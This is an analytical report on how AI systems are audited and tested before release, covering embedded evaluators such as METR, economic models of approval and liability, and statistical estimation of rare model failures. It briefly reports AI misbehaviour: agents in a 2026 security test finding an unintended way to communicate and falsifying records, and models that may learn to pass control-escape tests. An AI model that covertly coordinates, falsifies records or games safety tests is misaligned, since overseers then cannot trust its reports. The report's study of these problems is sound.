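Manufacturers also choose and pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL), yet its mark has kept its value for more than a century. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded UL in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. UL tests samples of a product against published standards, then sends inspectors to the factory unannounced to check that the maker has not changed the design. Retailers and building inspectors look for the mark, and American workplace rules require approval from a recognised laboratory for much electrical equipment, so a manufacturer that fails the test loses sales. A laboratory that passed dangerous products would lose people's trust, because they can see when a product causes a fire.

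The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under a certificate required by European law but issued by private bodies. PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, and its founder later admitted that staff hid the evidence before TÜV's visits. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

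According to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier, TÜV, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined the company's business records or ordered a test of the implants. The court held that European law imposed no general duty to examine records or test products, although a certifier had to act if it saw signs that a product might not comply. French courts separately found TÜV negligent after years of appeals.

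Since the manufacturer paid in both cases, payment alone can't explain the difference. UL gathered its own evidence and made unannounced visits, while TÜV relied mainly on what PIP chose to show it. This contrast fits two of the conditions for accurate certification that Cihon and colleagues draw from earlier research: assessors should collect their own evidence and keep assessing after they issue the certificate. UL also had an easier task than an AI certifier would, because a badly designed lamp will overheat in a laboratory, whereas a rare AI failure may not appear in any test.

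### Auditors inside AI companies

AI companies still choose their own auditors, as plants in Gujarat used to, but not all of them pay those auditors. The nonprofit METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It gets most of its income from donors, takes no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses significant amounts of free access to their models.

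Between August and October 2026, METR had a small team at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which affects how much time anyone will have to find failures in the next model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team worked the equivalent of two or three full-time employees, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

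In October, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement that gives a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

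A developer can still remove the evidence from a third party's report. Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can then know that evidence is missing, but they cannot check the conclusion. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. White wrote that the redactions protected commercially sensitive information that could speed up other developers, and that Anthropic accepted they made METR's work harder to verify.

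Redactions do not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could state that, except where the report noted it, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

Such access can expose selective disclosure. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been true, but it misled readers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section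 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has few staff, it acknowledges that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also objects to the Anthropic chief executive's comparison of such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because METR has no similar authority. The threat to withdraw access could influence an evaluator as much as a fee does, because METR could not do this work without that access.

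There is some evidence against the charge that METR goes easy on Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic widened METR's access a few months later. One episode cannot show what would happen if a critical finding threatened a major release, but METR's criticism is the opposite of what Gujarat's auditors did when plants were paying them.

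Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to ordinary auditing. Accenture will test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic, and each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. Neither source of funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and sells help with AI to other businesses. Accenture would suffer if a model failed its clients, but also if a critical report scared them away from AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

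OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors that test AI models or study their inner workings. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI agrees on a scope with each assessor. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Customers deciding whether to buy a new model could lose a good deal from a delay of even a few weeks.

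### Proposals for stricter audits

Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding system. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety, because tests of a finished model cannot reveal all of these. Four *AI Assurance Levels* would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At the next level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would have more access to private information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

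Under the proposal, auditors would disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People who moved between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting the new job. An "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A company's board would see the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Findings would expire when the system changed, which could happen within weeks.

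The proposal calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients, but it does not make such a method a condition of auditing or adopt Gujarat's lottery and central fund. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that could expect more work if companies adopted the proposal. That is a reason to examine it closely, though these contributors also know best what access an auditor needs.

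Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that AI safety is ready for auditing. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a test for this may only have learned to pass it. If Cotra is right, even an independent auditor with full access could give only an expert opinion. Other experts need to see the evidence behind that opinion to challenge it, so redactions do more damage than in financial auditing, where the rules are settled.

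The main arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Access | Who may withhold findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, while Anthropic provides free use of its models | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic may redact, and METR may disclose that it did |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No standard yet |
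| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR takes no payment from AI companies | Within an agreed scope | OpenAI may redact and request delays |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal | The company, on standard terms | Open, with a call for alternatives to payment by the company | Extensive, and greater at higher levels | The public version may omit sensitive information |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company, as it hires the auditor | Not standardised | The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board |

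The White House accord of 29 September extends external auditing to all six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties, although President Trump called it morally binding and its text recognises that governments may eventually make the measures law. Some legislators already want to give independent verifiers a formal role.

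A company that breaks its promise would therefore risk mainly its reputation and the government's displeasure. It could also keep the promise by hiring an undemanding auditor. The timetable makes this easier, because the auditors must be in place by 31 December, but the minimum internal standards for the safety controls are not due until 31 January. Stan notes that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

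## The argument for compulsory testing before release

Legislators could go further than the White House accord by requiring tests before release and letting a regulator refuse any system that fails. The argument for doing so has four premises.

1. Some serious failures are hidden from the people they would harm.
2. Tests before release reveal enough of these failures.
3. Developers test too little, or keep the results to themselves, unless the law compels them.
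4. The harm that tests prevent is greater than the cost of testing and delay.

Buyers seldom notice rare errors and omissions, and bystanders have even less chance to, so some failures are almost certainly hidden. Whether tests reveal enough of them depends on the failure, because tests find frequent errors much more reliably than rare ones.

Whether the benefits exceed the costs is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a new system would bring its users $10 million a month in benefits, and a compulsory test costs $2 million and takes three months. The test then costs society $32 million. If one system in ten has a serious hidden defect and the test finds half of these defects, it is worthwhile only if a defect would do more than $640 million of damage. If the test finds only one defect in ten, the damage has to exceed $3.2 billion. Few AI scribes could do that much harm, but a model that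 can break into banks might. (The calculation leaves out safe systems that fail the test by mistake, which would raise both thresholds.)

Compulsory testing achieves nothing if developers would have run the same tests and published the results anyway. The argument for it therefore depends heavily on the claim that they would not, and the fact that buyers cannot see a system's quality is not enough to establish that claim.

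### A voluntary certificate or a ban

In the market described earlier, a safe system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth 40 and costs 30. Half the systems are safe, and each seller knows whether its own is safe. If sellers cannot prove which kind they have, only unsafe systems sell. The gain from trade then averages 5 per system, counting the safe ones that go unsold.

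Now suppose an honest certifier offers an error-free test for a fee *t* of less than 20. A safe seller buys the certificate, charges 100 and gains 20 − *t*. An unsafe seller would fail, so it doesn't apply. It sells at 40 to buyers who know its system is unsafe, and gains 10. The average gain is ½(20 − *t*) + ½ × 10, or 15 − *t*/2.

If the government bans untested systems instead, safe sellers still gain 20 − *t*, but unsafe ones sell nothing. The average gain falls to 10 − *t*/2.

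| Arrangement | Average gain per system | With a test that costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No proof of safety | 5 | 5 |
| Voluntary certificate | 15 − *t*/2 | 13 |
| Ban on untested systems | 10 − *t*/2 | 8 |

The ban is worse than the certificate by 5, whatever the test costs, because it stops people from buying a cheap system whose faults they know about and accept.

This changes if each unsafe system does harm of *h* to outsiders. The gain under the certificate then falls by *h*/2, while the gain under the ban stays the same. The ban is better only if *h* is more than 10, which is what buyer and seller together gain from an unsafe system. Liability could achieve the same result, because a seller that had to pay for the harm would withdraw its unsafe system whenever *h* exceeded 10. But victims would have to trace the harm, and the seller would have to be able to pay.

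A ban may also be better if buyers ignore certificates. Safe sellers then cannot charge more for a certified system, so they leave and the gain drops back to 5. Under a ban, buyers need to know only that the law exists, and the gain is 10 − *t*/2, which is more than 5 as long as the test costs less than 10. An experiment by Erlei and colleagues provides some evidence against this argument, because participants chose better when they could see a simple accuracy score.

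Certifiers may also be untrustworthy. Suppose certificates are free, every seller applies, and the certifier passes all the safe systems and half the unsafe ones. A third of certified systems are then unsafe, so a certified system is worth 80 on average, and sellers of safe systems only just cover their costs. A more lenient certifier would drive them out. Compulsion does not solve this by itself. The polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit audits by law, but the audits were misleading because the plants chose and paid the auditors. Compulsion does prevent sellers from avoiding a strict examiner by going without a certificate, which makes it easier to stop them from choosing their own examiner.

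If the only problem is that sellers know more than buyers, a credible certificate is enough. A mandate needs another reason, which could include harm to outsiders, buyers who ignore certificates, certifiers nobody can trust, or sellers who do not know how safe their own products are.

### When the developer does not know either

Suppose every system costs 50 to supply and is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40, and its developer cannot tell which without a test. Untested, it sells for 70, a gain of 20. A test costing *t* lets the developer sell only the good systems, which raises the average gain to 25 − *t*. A developer that can publish the result will therefore test if *t* is below 5, and no law is necessary. But if each bad system also does 40 of harm to outsiders, releasing untested systems brings society no net gain on average, so a test is worthwhile at any cost up to 25. Developers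 will not pay for tests that cost between 5 and 25 unless they are required to.

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models how a regulator can make firms test their products. A product's quality is a number between 0 and 1 that nobody knows for certain. The firm has a rough estimate, while the regulator knows only how common high and low estimates are. The firm can run up to two experiments, each of which costs money and publicly succeeds or fails. It can then give up or pay to apply for approval, which the regulator grants or refuses. The firm would gain from selling any product of quality above 0, but the regulator has a higher standard.

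Suppose a strong product starts with an estimated quality of 0.40, as if it had passed four tests out of ten, and a weak one starts with 0.30. Each experiment adds one test to the record. The regulator wants a quality of at least 0.41.

| Results so far | Estimate for a strong product | Estimate for a weak product |
|---|---|---|
| No experiments | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| One success | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| One success and one failure | 0.42 | 0.33 |
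| Two successes | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Without a regulator, neither firm would experiment. An experiment costs money and does not improve the product, and its result could not change the firm's decision, because the firm would want to sell even after a failure. With a regulator, even the strong product needs one success, and the weak one needs two before it truly meets the standard. The firm tests because it cannot sell without approval, though no rule in the model requires testing. The firm and the regulator both learn something neither knew before.

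The regulator still makes mistakes, because it sees the results but not the firm's own estimate. If strong and weak products are equally common, those that succeed once have an average quality of about 0.416. The regulator approves them all, including the weak ones, whose quality is 0.36. If weak products are more common, the regulator has to refuse some applicants after one success or wait for more evidence, so it delays or rejects some strong products.

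These errors also depend on firm size. In the model, after short testing, the regulator wrongly approves more products from large firms, for which experiments are cheap, and wrongly refuses more from small ones. After long testing the pattern reverses, because the regulator takes a small firm's willingness to keep paying for experiments as a sign of quality. Carpenter and Ting found consistent support in data on American drug approvals for the less intuitive prediction that larger firms get fewer bad products approved under some conditions.

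Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for AI. It assumes that every experiment is public, but an AI developer can run many tests privately and submit the best result, as Meta could when it tried 27 versions of an AI model on Chatbot Arena. It also assumes that the regulator has a higher standard, without explaining why. That standard might reflect harm to outsiders, but it might equally reflect officials' fear of blame, in which case the extra tests could cost more than they are worth.

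### Whether approval makes buyers more confident

Approval could also give buyers better information. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, added buyers to the model. Each buyer uses one product at a time, learns about it from experience, and switches when it looks worse than the best alternative. With approval, firms have run more experiments, so buyers start with less uncertainty about products they have never tried. This makes them more willing to use approved products, quicker to switch to better ones and more responsive to differences in price.

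This happens even if buyers do not mind risk, and even if approval hardly improves the average product. In the model, abandoning a product has a cost, so buyers hesitate to leave one they know for one they don't. A hospital that has trained its staff on one AI scribe is in a similar position. Uncertainty can instead attract buyers when they are free to try a product and drop it.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that requiring approval need not reduce consumption, although critics often assume that it does so by restricting supply. They cite research finding that people in American states with stricter food regulation consumed more of the regulated foods. This fits their argument, but those states did not require approval of each product.

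The model has only one firm applying for approval and leaves out many of the costs of regulation, so it cannot show that approval is worthwhile overall. It also assumes that buyers see the test results, trust the regulator and judge the evidence correctly. Most importantly for AI, it assumes that quality becomes apparent gradually, with no sudden disasters. The model therefore applies better to a scribe with a steady error rate than to a system that works well for a year and then helps someone attack a hospital's network.

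In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, to illustrate another effect of the veto. A drug company that expects to seek approval for many future products has good reason to behave well with the regulator, because a good reputation can make approval more likely and faster. The company therefore has a reputation to protect with a trained examiner, as well as with customers who may never notice a failure. AI developers release new models every few months, so they too would have a lot of future business at stake.

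### Testing combined with liability

A regulator's veto does not necessarily give developers the right incentives when they design a system. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that chooses how novel to make its system. Greater novelty makes the system more useful but its effects on outsiders less certain. Before deciding whether to release the system to everyone, the developer can try it on a small group of users, which in the model fully reveals these effects.

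Neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough on its own. If the regulator can only accept or refuse a finished system, the developer keeps the revenue from an accepted system without paying for the harm it does to others, so the developer still aims for too much novelty. If the law requires only a test, a developer may release a system even after learning that it will harm others.

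Full liability would solve both problems, but companies can't pay more than they have. Suppose a system would earn 100 and do harm of either 0 or 500, with equal probability, and the developer can pay at most 100. Without a test, the developer expects to earn 50 and releases the system, although the expected loss to society is 150. If a small trial shows that the harm will be 500, the developer has nothing to gain from a release, because it would have to hand over everything it earned. Testing and liability together therefore come close to the best outcome even when liability is limited, and nobody has to approve the release. This works only if little is lost by running the trial, and in the model the main loss is the benefit that users miss while they wait.

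In a revised version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) conclude instead that the best policy is a compulsory trial with a limited number of users, followed by approval or withdrawal depending on the results. The new model assumes that the developer has already designed its system and is more optimistic about the risks than the regulator, who cannot observe how optimistic the developer is.

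Liability fails here because an optimistic developer expects to pay little in damages. Say a system would earn 100, and the regulator expects it to do harm of 150 while the developer expects 60. Even if fully liable, the developer expects a profit of 40 and releases the system. Liability works in this model only if the two sides agree about the risks and the developer can pay for all the damage. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. But an optimistic developer also expects more from a trial, so it wants to include too many people. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know the developer's beliefs, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

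A limit on the number of users in a trial avoids the problem. Suppose the chance that a trial reveals the risk is proportional to the square root of the number of users, reaching 50% at 2,500 users and 100% at 10,000. If the regulator thinks 2,500 is the best number, a developer that thinks the ratio of benefit to cost is twice as high will want 10,000. The regulator can set the limit at 2,500 without asking what the developer believes, because every developer more optimistic than the regulator will want at least that many users.

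"Compulsory testing" in this model therefore means a staged release with a ceiling on the number of users, rather than laboratory tests. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in April 2026, when it gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release. In their model, developers also run trials voluntarily when they expect to suffer from the harm themselves, but on a larger scale than the regulator would choose. If releasing a system even to a few users is irreversible, for example because they can copy it, a trial has no benefit in the model, and the regulator should allow or forbid the release based on what it already expects.

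The revised model supports approval more strongly than the 2023 version, but it measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer is right, the policy that is optimal in the model blocks a useful system. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two disagree little. But a regulator may be unable to tell whether a confident developer is well informed or merely optimistic. The model also leaves out political influence on regulators and the cost of complying with their rules.

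### Rules that make unsafe developers stay away

If developers know how safe their systems are, a regulator may be able to use that knowledge without seeing inside the company. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) propose licences that developers pay to apply for and that let them earn more when their test results are better. The regulator sets the terms so that a non-compliant developer expects to lose money by applying and chooses not to.

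For example, suppose the law requires an error rate below 1%. Each applicant pays $1 million, and the regulator tests its system on 300 randomly chosen cases. If the system makes no errors, the developer may sell it and can earn up to $20 million. Otherwise, the developer may not sell it. A system with an error rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing, worth up to about $980,000. That is less than the fee, so its developer doesn't apply. A system with an error rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance, worth up to $14.8 million. Trying again does not help the developer of the unsafe system, because every attempt costs more than it earns on average.

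Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can separate compliant from non-compliant developers only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails. (The set of failing results must also be closed, meaning it includes its boundary.) Checklists with several requirements often violate the mixture condition. Suppose a diagnostic system must have an error rate of no more than 6% for men and no more than 6% for women. One model has error rates of 10% for men and 0% for women, and another has the reverse. Both fail, but a system that picks between them with equal probability for each patient has an error rate of 5% for both groups and passes.

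The developer's expected earnings from the mixture are the average of its expected earnings from each model. If the licence makes both models unprofitable, the mixture is unprofitable too, so the regulator must either admit some failing systems or exclude some that comply. Singh and colleagues regard the mixture as a way around the rule, since neither model has improved. Patients might disagree, because each group now faces a risk below the limit.

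The scheme assumes that developers are rational and, in its basic form, that they know how their systems will perform. A developer that wrongly believes its error rate is 0.1% will pay the fee and apply. The fee deters developers that knowingly offer unsafe systems, but it protects much less against those that are honestly too optimistic, like the ones in the 2026 model of Guerreiro and colleagues.

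### Objections to a regulator's veto

Delaying a release can itself cause harm. Even the worst medical AI system that Wu and colleagues tested was safer than doing nothing, so a regulator that held back a mediocre system could leave some patients worse off. The International Center for Law and Economics says that waiting before regulating has value because governments may learn more about the harms in the meantime. It recommends rules that expire and compulsory reviews of the rules that remain. But waiting before releasing a system has value for the same reason. Which kind of waiting is better depends largely on which mistake is easier to undo. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, though often slowly, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

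Compulsory tests can also protect large companies from competition. A $2 million test costs 0.2% of a year's revenue for a firm that earns $1 billion and 40% for one that earns $5 million. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, from the American think tank AEI, makes this argument about laws like Colorado's, which impose testing and audit costs on companies that deploy AI. Large firms can also more easily afford the lawyers and insurance it mentions, so relying on liability instead of tests would not remove their advantage. A government could pay for small firms' tests or exempt systems that can do little damage. Exempting companies only because they are small would be riskier, because a small company can release a dangerous model.

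Large firms may also come to control the regulator. *Certified Uncertain* (Depp, 2026), an essay published by an American advocacy group, draws on the economist George Stigler's argument that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AI developers have the money and expertise to influence how tests are designed, and would prefer tests that their own models pass. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* counters that such capture varies in degree and kind between agencies, and that systematic evidence for it has long been weak. These are good reasons not to treat capture as inevitable, but they do not show that it is rare. Certifiers that depend on developers' fees face similar pressure, so a regulator only needs to be more independent than the realistic alternative.

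Depp's main objection is that no finite set of tests can show how an AI system will behave with every user, tool and update. He cites a security test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents found an unintended way to communicate, and some learned to falsify parts of the record. He wants developers to build safety in from the start and keep checking it, without needing permission to release. Tests cannot prove safety, but Depp acknowledges that clinical trials cannot prove a drug safe for every patient either. A test can be worth requiring if it prevents enough harm, even though some dangerous systems will pass.

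The more serious danger is that people become careless with approved systems. Suppose an AI scribe makes 100 serious errors a year, and a doctor who checks its notes catches 80 of them. A compulsory test leads the vendor to remove half the errors. If the doctor now trusts the scribe and catches only half of the remaining 50, 25 errors reach patients instead of 20. The greater confidence that Carpenter and colleagues count as a benefit would then make patients less safe. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing what it tested and what error rate it found, rather than only that the system passed.

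Approval can weaken liability too. Depp cites *Riegel v. Medtronic*, in which the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred state-law suits over its design and labelling. Legislators would have to rule out such a bar for AI if they wanted testing and liability to work together, as they do in the 2023 model by Guerreiro and colleagues. Depp argues that passing a federal evaluation should not be an automatic defence.

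### How well AI suits approval

Even a well-designed approval law needs a clearly defined product to approve and a way to catch people who evade it. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that help approval work for medicines and find that the most advanced AI systems meet several of them poorly.

| Condition | Medicines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product to approve | A particular molecule | A model that others can retrain, modify or connect to new tools |
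| Identifiable firms | The company that applies for approval | A few leading developers, but many businesses that adapt their models |
| Measurable risks | Known dangers, such as liver damage, with statistics on each | Few agreed measures, and some dangers that nobody has yet imagined |
| Visible testing | Trials that hospitals, funders and regulators know about | Tests that companies can run privately |
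| Visible development | Unapproved drugs are hard to sell through doctors and insurers | Large training projects need data centres, but smaller changes and foreign projects are harder to detect |
| Supporting institutions | Doctors, pharmacists, insurers and courts | Professions and legal rules still at an early stage |

The product that needs approval is hard to define. If every modification needs new approval, the regulator will soon have more work than it can handle. If none does, a developer can win approval for a harmless version and change it afterwards. Approving only the original model also does not cover the business that connects it to patient records or a bank's payment system. That business may create the risk but lack the access and expertise to test for it.

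Approval before release may also come too late. A failed drug that stays in a laboratory harms few people, but thieves could copy a dangerous AI model before its developer applies to sell it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would need to approve some large training projects before they begin. This would guard against dangers that testing the finished model cannot prevent, but the regulator would have to decide before anyone could examine what the model can do.

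They consider two obstacles the most serious. One is the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions on development and release. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but nothing similar existed for AI. The six METR staff with access to Anthropic's internal tools are a beginning, but they have no power to stop a release. The other obstacle, perhaps the greater one, is that regulators lack established indicators of catastrophic risk. Drug regulators can compare thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes from which to estimate the likelihood of one.

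Approval is more feasible because the industry is concentrated, and a regulator can watch a handful of large developers more easily than thousands of small ones. Rules that protect those developers from competition would also make the regulator's work easier, so an agency that is supposed to treat newcomers fairly would have an incentive to keep them out. If training becomes much cheaper, the advantage of having few developers to watch will shrink regardless of the rules.

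Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. The American drug law of 1906 let officials remove medicines from the market but gave them no general power to block new ones before sale. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as scientists developed better ways to test drugs. AI regulators could begin with reporting requirements and use what they learn to decide which tests a system must pass before release. This gradual approach works if early failures are small enough to learn from. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst risks may call for strict rules from the start, because society might not recover from a failure that severe.

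## What tests before release can reveal

A regulator can block a dangerous system only if a test shows that it is dangerous. Tests are good at revealing frequent failures, but rarer failures take more trials to detect, and the number needed soon becomes a serious obstacle.

### The rule of three

Suppose a vendor runs an AI scribe on 300 consultations and finds no serious errors. A scribe that made a serious error once in 100 consultations would have a 5% chance of that result, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The vendor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%. This is an example of the *rule of three*, which says that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons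 who had not yet seen a particular complication. It works for more than about 30 trials. With only two trials, as in Ontario's test of AI scribes, even a perfect score would have ruled out only error rates above 78%.

To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, or 4.7 million if one failure occurs. A system that fails once in a million uses would still fail 1,000 times a day if people used it a billion times a day.

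The rule ignores anything the tester already knew. If a new scribe differs only slightly from one that has written millions of notes safely, 300 error-free notes suggest an error rate far below 1%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend combining this knowledge with the test result, and warn that deliberately cautious limits can lead to bad decisions. A hospital that treated 1% as the new scribe's actual error rate might keep an old one with errors in 0.5% of notes, even though the new one may well be better.

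Road deaths are so rare that it takes a very long test to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered about that distance, but only by going into service with passengers. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same 100-car fleet.

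Lesser failures are much easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock found that the fleet could show it matched the human rate of reported injuries after two months without an injury, and the rate of reported crashes after one month without a crash. Human drivers cause about one death for every 174 reported crashes, but a regulator who used that ratio to estimate deaths from driverless cars might be wrong, because their ratio may be different. A car that parks perfectly but occasionally fails to detect a lorry on a motorway would have few crashes, many of them fatal. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before release. They recommended simulations, pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

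### When trials differ from real use

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A million test questions made by rewording a thousand originals contain much less information than a million unrelated ones. Real users ask things that no tester thought of, and some keep trying until the system does something it shouldn't.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models 313 harmful requests to measure how repeating a request affects the chance of a harmful answer. With one answer per request, a model from Meta gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, but with 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Harmless-looking differences in wording also changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A test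 that asks each question once, in one wording, may therefore reveal little about a product that millions of people will use.

### Finding rare failures with fewer trials

Testers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up, for example by having experts or other AI models look for questions that produce dangerous answers. A search can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often the failure will happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones because the testers looked in the wrong place.

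Other methods try to estimate how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues altered each model so that it misbehaved more often, counted the harmful answers and then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called *importance sampling*, let them estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. An ordinary sample of 500 would have a 95% chance of containing no such failure.

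*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the setting where the researchers could best check the answers, the method was over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling. The estimates were still rough. On the smaller of the two models tested, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16. Both models were far smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers also had to fix the input and define the event beforehand, so the method can only measure failures that someone has already imagined.

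Some methods for estimating how often a model fails search for inputs that trigger the failure. For the rarest failures, they often find no such inputs and estimate the failure rate as zero, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). A regulator who took that zero as evidence of safety would be misled.

Jones and colleagues use small tests to forecast the results of larger ones. For each test question, they measure the probability of a dangerous answer, even if the model never gives one during the test. The highest of these probabilities rises along a fairly regular curve as the number of questions grows, and the researchers extend that curve to larger numbers. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Such forecasts can distinguish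 a negligible risk from a serious one but could hardly settle whether a product meets a precise legal limit. They also assume that the test questions resemble the ones users will ask.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test based on real conversations. The company removes the old model's last answer from recent conversations and has an unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders then count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across several releases, the typical forecast of how often a misbehaviour would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that when the rate of a misbehaviour changed substantially, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases out of 13. Tests built from difficult prompts were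 right in 7 out of 13.

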